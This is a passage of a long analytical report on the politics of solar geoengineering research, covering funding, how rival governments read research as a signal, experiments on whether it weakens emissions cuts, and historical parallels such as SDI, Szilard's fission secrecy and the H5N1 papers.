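The counts disagree most about 2025. Sanborn and Sapinski found just over $60 million for that year, nearly all of it from ARIA, while the parliamentary briefing gives more than $60 million from private sources alone. A single deal probably explains much of the difference. Sanborn and Sapinski (2026) say in *Qui finance et qui paie*, a French version of their summary, that they stopped collecting data in September 2025, just before news broke that the start-up Stardust Solutions would receive $60 million from investors. Including it would double their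 total for the year. They also report that philanthropies make up more than half of funders by number and governments less than 12%, but ARIA alone provided over two-fifths of the money they could trace.

All these sums are small. SRM360 had found another $92.6 million in commitments for 2025 to 2029, whereas the world invested more than $2 trillion in the energy transition in 2024 alone. If observers judged by cost alone, they would conclude that governments had only a mild interest in the research.

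Other governments may also interpret funding in light of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its members agreed to keep warming well below 2°C, but each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and nobody can force it to comply. The agreement therefore relies partly on each country's confidence that the others will do their share. A government that pays to study artificial cooling may be insuring itself against other countries' failure, or it may have given up on the goal and expect to fall short itself. Sikorsky and Ellison link the growth of research to the first explanation, a fear that the world will miss the goal.

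The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which published Sanborn and Sapinski's report, wants all funding for solar geoengineering to end and argues that funding geoengineering diverts money from real climate solutions. Sanborn and Sapinski suggest that technology billionaires fund the work to protect their wealth from rapid decarbonisation. They base this on where the donors made their fortunes and what a few of them have said in public, which is weak evidence of motive. A desire to protect private wealth also can't explain why a public agency like ARIA funds the work.

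It is harder to find out how other governments interpret the British funding. Vanuatu and much of Africa oppose the use of solar geoengineering, but ARIA can't have caused that, because an African-led group had already proposed a ban at the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, months before ARIA's announcement. Two months after the announcement, Britain tightened its climate target to an 81% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2035. Meeting that target would cost far more than ARIA's programme, so the target should do more than the official disclaimer to convince other countries that Britain is hedging, as long as Britain keeps to it.

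### Missile defence and the word "laboratories"

In a speech in March 1983, Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Over the next decade, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) spent about $30 billion on research into ways of shooting down missiles, including lasers and interceptors in orbit. Reagan saw it as purely defensive, though he had acknowledged in the speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Soviet leaders noticed that an imperfect shield couldn't stop a full Soviet attack but might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, so the United States could attack without much fear of retaliation.

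The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was supposed to rule out that danger. It allowed each side a small ground-based defence and prohibited the development, testing and deployment of space-based ones. It did not restrict research, partly because neither side could have checked what happened in the other's laboratories. In October 1985 Reagan's officials announced a new interpretation of the treaty that would let the United States develop and test space-based defences using new physical principles, such as lasers. They added that SDI would keep to the old interpretation for the time being. Soviet leaders had good reason to take the announcement more seriously than the reassurance, because a government that only wanted to do research wouldn't have needed a new interpretation.

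Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik a year later. They nearly agreed to halve their long-range nuclear arsenals, and even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev would agree only if both sides kept to the treaty for ten more years and confined work on space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan was willing to accept the ten years but not the restriction to laboratories. He compared the shield to the gas masks that armies kept after poison gas was banned, and offered to share it once it worked. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the United States wouldn't even share its dairy equipment. They went home without an agreement.

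The dispute over one word makes sense in terms of signalling. Gorbachev could accept research, which hedgers and attackers both do and which he couldn't have monitored anyway. But tests in space would have been visible, expensive and hard to explain unless the Americans meant to deploy the shield. For Reagan, giving up the tests meant having no way to learn whether it worked.

Gorbachev later softened his position, although SDI continued. In February 1987 he agreed to treat medium-range missiles separately, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate them. The two countries didn't agree to cut long-range missiles until 1991, after Soviet leaders had dropped their condition about SDI. They may have dropped it because they had become less worried about the technology itself. The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued in Moscow in February 1987 that an opponent could always defeat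 such a shield cheaply, and that the Soviet Union should stop making disarmament depend on it. If Soviet leaders believed the shield wouldn't work, they had less reason to worry about what the United States intended to do with it. It isn't clear how much Sakharov's advice influenced them.

### Secret research on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that followed Nixon's decision, prohibits making or keeping germs in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A flask of anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine programme but illegal in a weapons programme. The treaty has no inspectors, so members have to judge one another's purposes from the outside.

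On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In one, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. In another, the Defense Department had assembled a miniature germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy and used it to make harmless bacteria, to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The third was a plan to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines, as Russian scientists had reported doing. American officials called the projects defensive and legal. But they had left them out of the annual declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange to reassure one another, and some government lawyers had doubted that copying the bomb was allowed.

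The officials' motives were probably the ones they gave. But they would surely have assumed the worst if they had found a copied germ bomb and plans for a new anthrax strain in Iraq. A foreign government that knew about the projects, and knew they had been left out of the declarations, had no good way to tell whether the work was for defence or preparation for an attack.

It is hard to tell how much trust the disclosure destroyed, because so much else happened that year. In July, before the newspaper's report, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the treaty, arguing that they would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters followed. In December a conference to review the treaty broke up after the United States proposed ending the negotiations on inspections. The secret projects gave critics a new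 explanation for the American position, that the government had something to hide. But no country left the treaty over them, and the draft agreement had already failed.

### Negotiation exercises of 2026

ARIA has paid for studies of how governments might behave when solar geoengineering is under active debate. One of them, *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes four possible situations in 2036. It draws on more than 100 interviews, workshops with a further 130 people, and a separate assessment by 22 experts. In one scenario, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere and nobody can check whether it is true. The researchers conclude that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position, whether they want to deter the use of the technology or make it possible.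 Avoiding that weakness is another innocent reason for a government to fund research, so observers have another reason not to assume that it plans to use the technology.

In a companion project led by Danielle Young of the University of Leeds, people played out the negotiations. Over three two-day simulations, 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners represented governments and other parties, each with its own aims and red lines. They did not agree on rules for stratospheric aerosol injection in any of the three. ARIA reports that rivalry and sovereignty drove the talks more than the climate did. Players representing states exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often ignored the scientists in the room.

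In an exercise in London, players sat on an emergency UN committee that met in the present, in September 2027 and in September 2028, according to TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male*. According to Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), which draws on a report in *Wired*, the American and Chinese players refused any rule that might limit their own research or give the other side an advantage. After the players heard rumours of suspicious research flights, the talks turned into accusations. Some of the suspicions were false, but delegations left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes.

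The simulations played out the security dilemma of countries A and B with real people, but they are limited evidence of what governments would do. The organisers designed the setting to mirror today's tensions, so some of the rivalry was there from the start. The players had no voters to answer to and nothing to lose from walking out. All three simulations failed, leaving no successful one for comparison, and the organisers didn't run a version in which nobody was funding research, so the exercises can't isolate the effect of funding. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), an abstract from a British conference on international studies, defends open-ended simulations of this kind as a way to explore where governance might fail, which is a fair description of what they can do. ARIA, which funds independent research and monitoring, concludes that the world needs more of both.

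### How often governments change course

It would be hard to prove that research funding changed another government's commitments. Proof would require evidence that the change came after the funding, records of the funding being given as a reason, and grounds for thinking that the change wouldn't have happened anyway.

The atomic bomb comes close. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that German scientists were studying uranium, and the American government began to pay for research of its own. Fear of a German bomb helped turn that research into the Manhattan Project, although the German effort never came near to producing a weapon. SDI is also well documented. Records of the Reykjavik meeting show Gorbachev making disarmament conditional on limits to an American research programme, and in 1985 Soviet leaders had approved new military projects partly in response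 to it. (They had begun some of their work on laser weapons in the 1970s, so SDI can't be the whole explanation.)

These cases prove that the mechanism is real, but both involved military rivals and technologies with an obvious military use. Reagan also said from the beginning that he wanted a working shield. A civilian programme to study cloud physics, funded by a government that says it doesn't want the technology, is a much weaker signal. The biodefence case shows suspicion and bad faith but no clear change in countries' commitments.

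For solar geoengineering, the evidence so far shows only that governments might react. Möller and Young note that members of the US Congress have often asked in hearings whether rival powers are studying it, rather than whether it would help the climate. That suggests they would care about the answer, but it isn't evidence of a change in policy. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, has to infer several states' positions from public information. No government is known to have started a programme or weakened a climate pledge because of ARIA's money. However, the sums were tiny until recently, and governments rarely explain such decisions at the time. Much of what historians know about Soviet reactions to SDI came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

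Refusing to fund research wouldn't remove suspicion either, because some suspicion is unrelated to research. Sikorsky and Ellison note that Iranian politicians regularly accuse Israel of stealing their country's rain, and that a Chinese disinformation campaign blamed an American "weather weapon" for the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

Experts disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. At a workshop held by Resources for the Future and Harvard, one speaker argued that open, publicly run national programmes would gradually establish shared norms, while a moratorium would stifle research without restraining the countries most likely to act (Resources for the Future, 2025). Another emphasised the dangers of a country acting alone, which could increase support for a moratorium. Sikorsky and Ellison want civilian agencies to lead the research in public. The Centre for Future Generations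 recommends independent monitoring of the atmosphere, which would be useful to both supporters and opponents of the technology. Of these measures, monitoring deals most directly with B's problem because it could show whether A's suspicious flights had released anything, although it can't reveal A's motive.

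## Whether studying a remedy weakens the effort to prevent the problem

Research can also change what people do at home before it produces any results. If they believe that a way of cooling the planet is coming, they may do less to stop it from warming. Climate researchers call this mitigation deterrence ("mitigation" means cutting emissions). In the worked example on the value of research, this effect was the cost of 20 that arose whatever the research found.

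Many people call this concern moral hazard, a term from insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to install smoke alarms, because the insurer would pay for most of the damage. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes how the legal scholar Albert Lin extended the idea to geoengineering. Lin compared research to an insurance policy, the government that pays for it to the insurer, and the public to the insured. The comparison is loose, because no outside insurer will pay for damage to the climate, but people who cut emissions less today would still shift much of the risk to later generations.

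### Who might do less

If a remedy seems possible, individuals might fly more, and voters might stop supporting a carbon tax. Governments might set weaker targets or quietly miss the ones they have. Companies might cite the remedy to argue against closing a coal-fired power station, whether or not they believe in it. These reactions would affect emissions by very different amounts. A long flight emits a tonne or two of carbon dioxide per passenger, while a large coal-fired power station emits several million tonnes a year.

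In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was already publicly promoting geoengineering as an alternative to a bill that would have capped emissions. *The changing shape of climate technofixes* (Low, 2026) argues that many of the actors making the climate crisis worse also promote speculative technologies as an answer to it. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that anyone has cut emissions less as a result. The bill Gingrich opposed failed in the Senate, but it had many other opponents there.

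The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* treats competition for money as a separate problem. A government could be just as willing to cut emissions but have less money to do it. Research budgets are far too small for this to matter yet, though deploying the technology would cost much more.

### When doing less would make sense

Doing less to prevent a problem is sometimes the right response to a possible remedy. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, so a sensible government makes every cut that costs less than $100 a tonne. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that solar geoengineering will become available and halve the damage. (Some damage would remain because carbon dioxide also makes the oceans more acidic.) The expected damage from a tonne is then 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $100 = $70, and the government should drop the cuts that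 cost between $70 and $100.

If the technology never arrives, the government will regret dropping them, but it made a reasonable bet. A government that treated the technology as certain would stop at $50 and also drop the cuts that cost between $50 and $70. That would be a mistake even if the technology did arrive, just as driving without a seat belt is a mistake even if you don't crash.

Supporters of research nearly always say that solar geoengineering is no substitute for cutting emissions. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, argues that some of their reasoning implies the opposite. They say that governments should generally adopt policies that reduce costs, and that solar geoengineering, if safe, would reduce the costs of warming. The same reasoning supports cutting emissions more slowly, which would also reduce costs as long as something else prevented the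 extra harm. Power stations could run to the end of their working lives, and fossil fuel workers would have longer to retrain. Appealing to the interests of the world's poorest people also supports slower cuts, because they benefit from steel, concrete and shipping, which still produce a lot of carbon dioxide.

Economic models give similar results. In a 2018 model by Heutel and colleagues, adding solar geoengineering raises the peak amount of carbon in the atmosphere under the best policy from about 1,780 billion tonnes to 1,850 billion. Clark calculates that this means emitting roughly 600 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide in total, or about 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Even the lower peak is about twice what the atmosphere holds now, so the model's best policy involves far more warming than governments have agreed to accept.

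People who say solar geoengineering shouldn't delay emissions cuts may therefore disagree without noticing. An economist may mean that governments shouldn't emit more than is optimal once the technology exists, which permits the extra 600 billion tonnes. Clark suspects that most other people mean governments shouldn't emit more than they should have without it, which rules those tonnes out.

Clark argues against the economists' conclusion by looking at what slower emissions cuts would do to later generations. She doesn't argue that solar geoengineering is too uncertain to justify any delay, because that objection would disappear if research showed the technology to be safe. Later generations would have to keep cooling the planet until somebody removed the extra carbon dioxide, because stopping early would cause "termination shock", a rapid rise to the temperature the planet would otherwise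 have reached. Using machines to filter 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of the air, which is near the top of the range in climate models, would take more than half as much energy as the whole world uses today. Clark compares this to an addiction, which diverts people from things they care about more.

An economist could reply that a good model would include the cost of removal, and would justify less delay if that cost were high. This reply accounts for the total cost but doesn't answer Clark's complaint that later generations would have no real choice about paying it.

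If a government cut emissions more slowly because it expected to use solar geoengineering, it could also make using the technology a worse idea. In the model used for *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, solar geoengineering is beneficial only if the world also cuts emissions strongly, the risk of failure is extremely low and the cooling ends gradually.

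### What people do when they hear about the remedy

Most of the evidence on individuals comes from experiments in which researchers tell some people about solar geoengineering and compare them with others. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave German internet users €10 each. They could keep the money or buy carbon offsets at €1 apiece, each paying for a 50 kg cut in carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about the benefits and risks of stratospheric aerosol injection. Another read more about future warming, so the researchers could check whether reading a longer text made a difference by itself.

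People who read about aerosol injection bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 for those who read the basic text and 4.22 for those who read more about warming. Those differences could be due to chance. After adjusting for factors such as education and a sense of moral duty, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about aerosol injection led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.011).

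However, participants answered the questions used for that adjustment after reading the texts, which may have influenced their answers. Merk and colleagues also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for taking less than 12 minutes. The experiment is decent evidence against a large drop in effort, but weaker evidence of a rise.

If the rise in offset purchases was real, fear may explain it. Of those who read about aerosol injection, 42% said it made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said it made them less alarmed. But people who were no more alarmed than before also bought extra offsets. Merk and colleagues think these people wanted to keep the climate from getting bad enough for somebody to use the technology. That would explain why people who objected even to laboratory research bought more offsets, though people who accepted such research also bought more.

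A Yale team also found that reading about a remedy can increase concern about the problem. British and American participants who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about regulating pollution (Bodansky and Parker, 2021, *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*).

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo worried that people might behave differently if they guessed what an experiment was about, so in March 2022 they asked Americans to read three short texts on different topics. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing, and the third text was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts. They could then give some of it to a climate charity or another cause, and click on a petition about climate change or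 another topic. The results cover the 2,284 of 2,500 participants who passed the checks.

| Outcome | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Average climate gift, counting non-givers as 0 | 3.40p | 3.32p | 3.16p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
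| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about solar geoengineering, compared with reading about racism, made no statistically significant difference to any of the five outcomes. That doesn't prove there was no effect, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They ruled out a change of 5 percentage points in the share of people giving to the climate charity and a change of 0.21 points in support for a carbon tax. These limits aren't very tight, since a fall of 5 percentage points would mean losing about a third of the donors, but the actual estimates were much closer to zero.

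People who read about solar geoengineering reported a weaker intention to cut their own emissions than people who read about ordinary ways to cut emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo don't count this as moral hazard, because people who read about racism reported almost the same intention as the solar geoengineering group. But the difference would matter if news about solar geoengineering replaced news about wind farms and home insulation.

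*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which involved about 340,000 people on Facebook. It tested whether messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal changed people's support for a big American environmental charity, compared with ordinary climate messages. The messages had little or no effect in either direction, except with extreme messengers and framings. The setting was realistic, but supporting a charity on Facebook takes much less commitment than paying a carbon tax.

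Wording may explain some of the conflicting results. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, by an amount that depended on the description. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, the effect disappears when people hear the technology described as a risky complement to emissions cuts. But supporters of research can't control how politicians or advertisers describe geoengineering.

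### Games about a shared disaster

In laboratory games, unlike in these experiments, the players' choices affect one another. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry and colleagues (2022) had groups of people with differing interests decide how much to pay towards preventing a shared disaster. Players paid more towards prevention, on average, when they could also use solar geoengineering.

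In a later game, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were. Players still generally spent more on prevention when the technology was available, but that spending fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain. Players who stood to gain most from the technology tended to spend less on prevention, while those it might harm spent more, to reduce its role.

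That result is awkward for supporters of research, because research is supposed to make a technology more effective and less uncertain. People who are alarmed by a crude idea today may relax once scientists have spent 20 years improving it. The experiments with short texts can't detect this change, because they measure reactions to a technology nobody has developed yet.

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, gave some players the role of policymaker and others the role of citizen. Citizens kept paying for prevention even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected moral hazard, meaning that citizens would stop paying. They therefore didn't use geoengineering, although everyone would have been better off if they had. Real governments can't be sure that geoengineering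 would leave everyone better off, so they have better reasons to hesitate than the policymakers in the game did.

### From individuals to governments

Merk and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to policymakers, as do Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo. A person who buys an offset gives up a euro, whereas a minister who postpones a carbon tax may please a powerful industry and millions of drivers. The minister will also hear from lobbyists for years, rather than read one balanced text. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo point out that politicians depend on voters, so a public that still wanted emissions cuts could restrain them. But voters may not notice when a government lets a power station stay open for another ten years.

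Bodansky and Parker use Britain as a test. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on geoengineering that recommended spending £100 million on research. The government then funded three projects on solar geoengineering, which ended in 2014. By 2021 British emissions had fallen by more than 30% since the report, and the country had a legally binding target of net zero. Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what Britain would have done otherwise. The projects were also small, and Britain was replacing coal with gas and wind for other reasons, so a slight weakening of effort would have been hard to see.

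Experts don't agree on what to expect either. SRM360's *Emissions survey* of November 2025 asked people who work on solar geoengineering how its use would affect progress on emissions cuts. Only 29 replied, and they differed on whether using it would speed up the cuts or delay them.

Better evidence would have to come from what governments do. If a government weakened a climate target and its cabinet papers gave solar geoengineering as a reason, that would be fairly direct proof. Researchers could also brief a random selection of legislators on the technology and compare their later votes on climate bills with those of other legislators. If coal companies' share prices regularly rose after unexpected good news about the technology, that would suggest investors expected governments to allow coal to be burned for longer.

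### Whether the fear justifies refusing research

Bodansky and Parker argue that research is the best protection against moral hazard, because it can dispel false hopes. Their example is ocean iron fertilisation, adding iron to the sea so that algae grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the seabed when they die. When scientists proposed it in 1988, it looked like a complete, if risky, answer to global warming. More than a dozen experiments at sea cast doubt on how well it worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers turned to other ideas. Without those experiments, Bodansky and Parker say, governments might have tried it on a large scale in a crisis.

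In *Green moral hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2022) advise campaigners who oppose solar geoengineering that, if people find the idea alarming, they can point to it as a sign of how serious climate change has become.

These are good reasons not to refuse research only because people might put less effort into prevention. But iron fertilisation lost support because the results were disappointing. If research on solar geoengineering went well, the same reasoning suggests that hopes would rise, and Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy's players cut their spending on prevention in those circumstances. Some opponents also think the damage begins before there are any results. Climate Analytics' *Solar radiation modification* argues that exploring the technology distracts from the need to halve emissions by 2030, and that even continuing to discuss how to govern it could help normalise it. Small research budgets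 limit the distraction but don't prevent this normalisation.

Bodansky and Parker accept that a government might relax its efforts to cut emissions, and they favour developing proposals that link action on solar geoengineering to those efforts. For example, a parliament could pay for the next stage of research only if the country had met its latest emissions target. Withholding the money would be hard, though, because a country that kept missing its targets would probably feel a greater need for the technology.

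## When research shows that a technology works

Signalling and mitigation deterrence can begin before anyone has a result. A successful result has four further effects. Other people learn that success is possible, which is the demonstration effect. The technology becomes easier to copy, because later researchers can avoid approaches that failed. People invest money and build careers in the technology, which is how lock-in begins. In a crisis, frightened governments feel pressure to use whatever is ready.

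The demonstration effect attracts rivals who want the technology badly, while cheaper copying also attracts people with little money or only a mild interest. Suppose a laboratory must spend c on a project that has a chance p of working. The project is worth starting only if success would be worth more than c/p. If c is 10 and p is 10%, that threshold is 100. News that somebody else has succeeded might raise p to 60%, even if the method stays secret, which would lower the threshold to about 17. If the method is published as well, c might fall to 2 and p might rise to 90%, which would lower the threshold to about 2.2.

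### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, soon after he fled the Nazis for England. In the uranium chain reaction that later proved important, a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists should share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His British colleagues disliked secrecy and thought his reaction wouldn't work.

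The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger much more plausible. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by preparing as if it would happen.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and saying he would send a cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers.

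At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to the French. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Szilard's group enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*, which printed nearly all the important American papers.

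Joliot-Curie replied a week later that he preferred to publish. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that two refugees in New York could hold everyone to an unprecedented pact. The French expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and they might not get the money to develop it if others published first. They also thought that copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. In a letter later that month, preserved in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard, he accepted an agreement in principle but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question. His condition was reasonable, because a laboratory that keeps quiet while others publish loses the credit and prevents very little.

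On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each split nucleus releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, and that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". How much harm the failure did is uncertain. British research later helped persuade Franklin Roosevelt to pursue a bomb, so silence in 1939 might have slowed the Allies as much as the Germans.

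### What secrecy achieved later

By 1940 everyone in the field knew that a chain reaction might be possible, but physicists could still make it harder for others to produce one by withholding results. The reactor they had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked them not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. German physicists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

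Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Germany was not trying very hard. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, cites an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people.

In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones, and he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates so that their authors would get the credit. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who kept quiet, because they had no established reputation to rely on. Breit's scheme worked without government involvement, and France's collapse at the time helped.

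The secrecy also aroused suspicion, as Georgy Flyorov's 1942 letter to Stalin shows. Flyorov was an army lieutenant who happened to get hold of foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He noticed that fission papers were missing because he had worked on fission himself. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but evidently not enough to hide the gap.

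The Soviet Union didn't hurry to build an atomic bomb, even after it had good evidence that one was possible. A British report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible, and it reached Moscow through a spy that October. Holloway says nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, but it grew slowly, and in early 1945 it probably employed no more people than the German project. After Hiroshima he made it the country's first priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it.

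A demonstration therefore has little effect on people who don't believe it or who have more urgent problems. Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival had the bomb and was willing to use it, so proof that the bomb worked can't explain the whole increase.

### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but 59% of known human cases have been fatal, according to *Dual-use decision making*. The true rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go unrecorded. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, showed that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals in this way.

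Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta that September, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts. The demonstration effect had therefore begun before the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee advising the US government, reached a decision about the papers. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The recommendation wasn't binding, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), which added that the government was working on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them.

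The board essentially accepted the demonstration effect but tried to keep the work from becoming easier to copy. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that, besides terrorism, the board feared a published method would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely.

In January 2012 the papers' main authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it was voluntary, and the researchers who wanted to do the work decided when the conditions were good enough.

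By then the NSABB had reversed its advice. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the researchers clarified their results and presented unpublished data, and both teams then revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that in March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

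The majority thought that the revised papers wouldn't help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus might be both, and that his paper could directly help an attacker. Even specialists who had read the same manuscript and heard the same experts could not agree on how dangerous the information was.

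They also disagreed about the benefits. Supporters of publication argued that laboratories tracking bird flu could look for the changes the two teams had found. Health agencies, they said, could use the results to choose vaccine strains and decide how much to stockpile. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so looking for these changes could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

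The majority also favored publishing because other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information. There was also no good way to share sensitive details with selected people without publishing them. The board still saw a "pressing need" for one, three months after the government had said it was working on it. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, accepted the new advice, and both papers came out by the end of June.

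The evidence since then hasn't settled the argument. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* reports that this research has informed surveillance and pandemic planning in parts of Asia and the Middle East. That is a real benefit, but it isn't the same as catching a dangerous strain earlier. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers, though anyone who did would have good reason to hide it.

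People who argue about a paper's benefits also tend not to separate its general finding from its details. The general finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals was enough to justify buying more vaccine. Only the laboratories doing surveillance needed the details, so the case for publishing them openly rests mostly on the difficulty of reaching those laboratories any other way. The board said that researchers and funders should deal with such problems early in a project, before a manuscript is ready. In 2014 the US government went further and paused funding for some experiments of this kind.

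### Stardust Solutions and the start of lock-in

Lock-in requires people who would lose something if a technology went unused. Solar geoengineering had few such people while universities and non-profits did most of the research, but two start-ups have recently entered the field. One of them, Make Sunsets, began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in 2022 and sells "cooling credits". LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, a reprint of an article by the German broadcaster DW, reports that the company had released 213 balloons by February 2026, too few to measurably affect the climate. Mexico responded by banning such releases.

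Stardust Solutions is a more serious business. Three physicists, two of whom had met at an Israeli national laboratory, founded it in 2023. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $60 million, the largest investment ever in a company of this kind, according to Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. That brought its total to $75 million. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* reports that the company wants to patent its particles and win government contracts to make them, release them in the stratosphere and monitor them.

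Under this business plan, Stardust's investors can expect a good return only if some government pays for the technology, so a finding against it could wipe out most of their investment. A university team doesn't have this financial interest, and a scientist can build a career on showing that stratospheric particles are dangerous.

The company has since tried to win trust. In April 2026 it released 14 pages of safety guidelines for the whole field, which has few rules (Hiar 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). In May it disclosed its particles, which it had kept secret. One design is silica and the other is calcium carbonate inside a silica shell. Stardust wrote most of the papers with university experts, but they had not yet gone through peer review, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. The company has also hired a law firm to lobby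 the US government.

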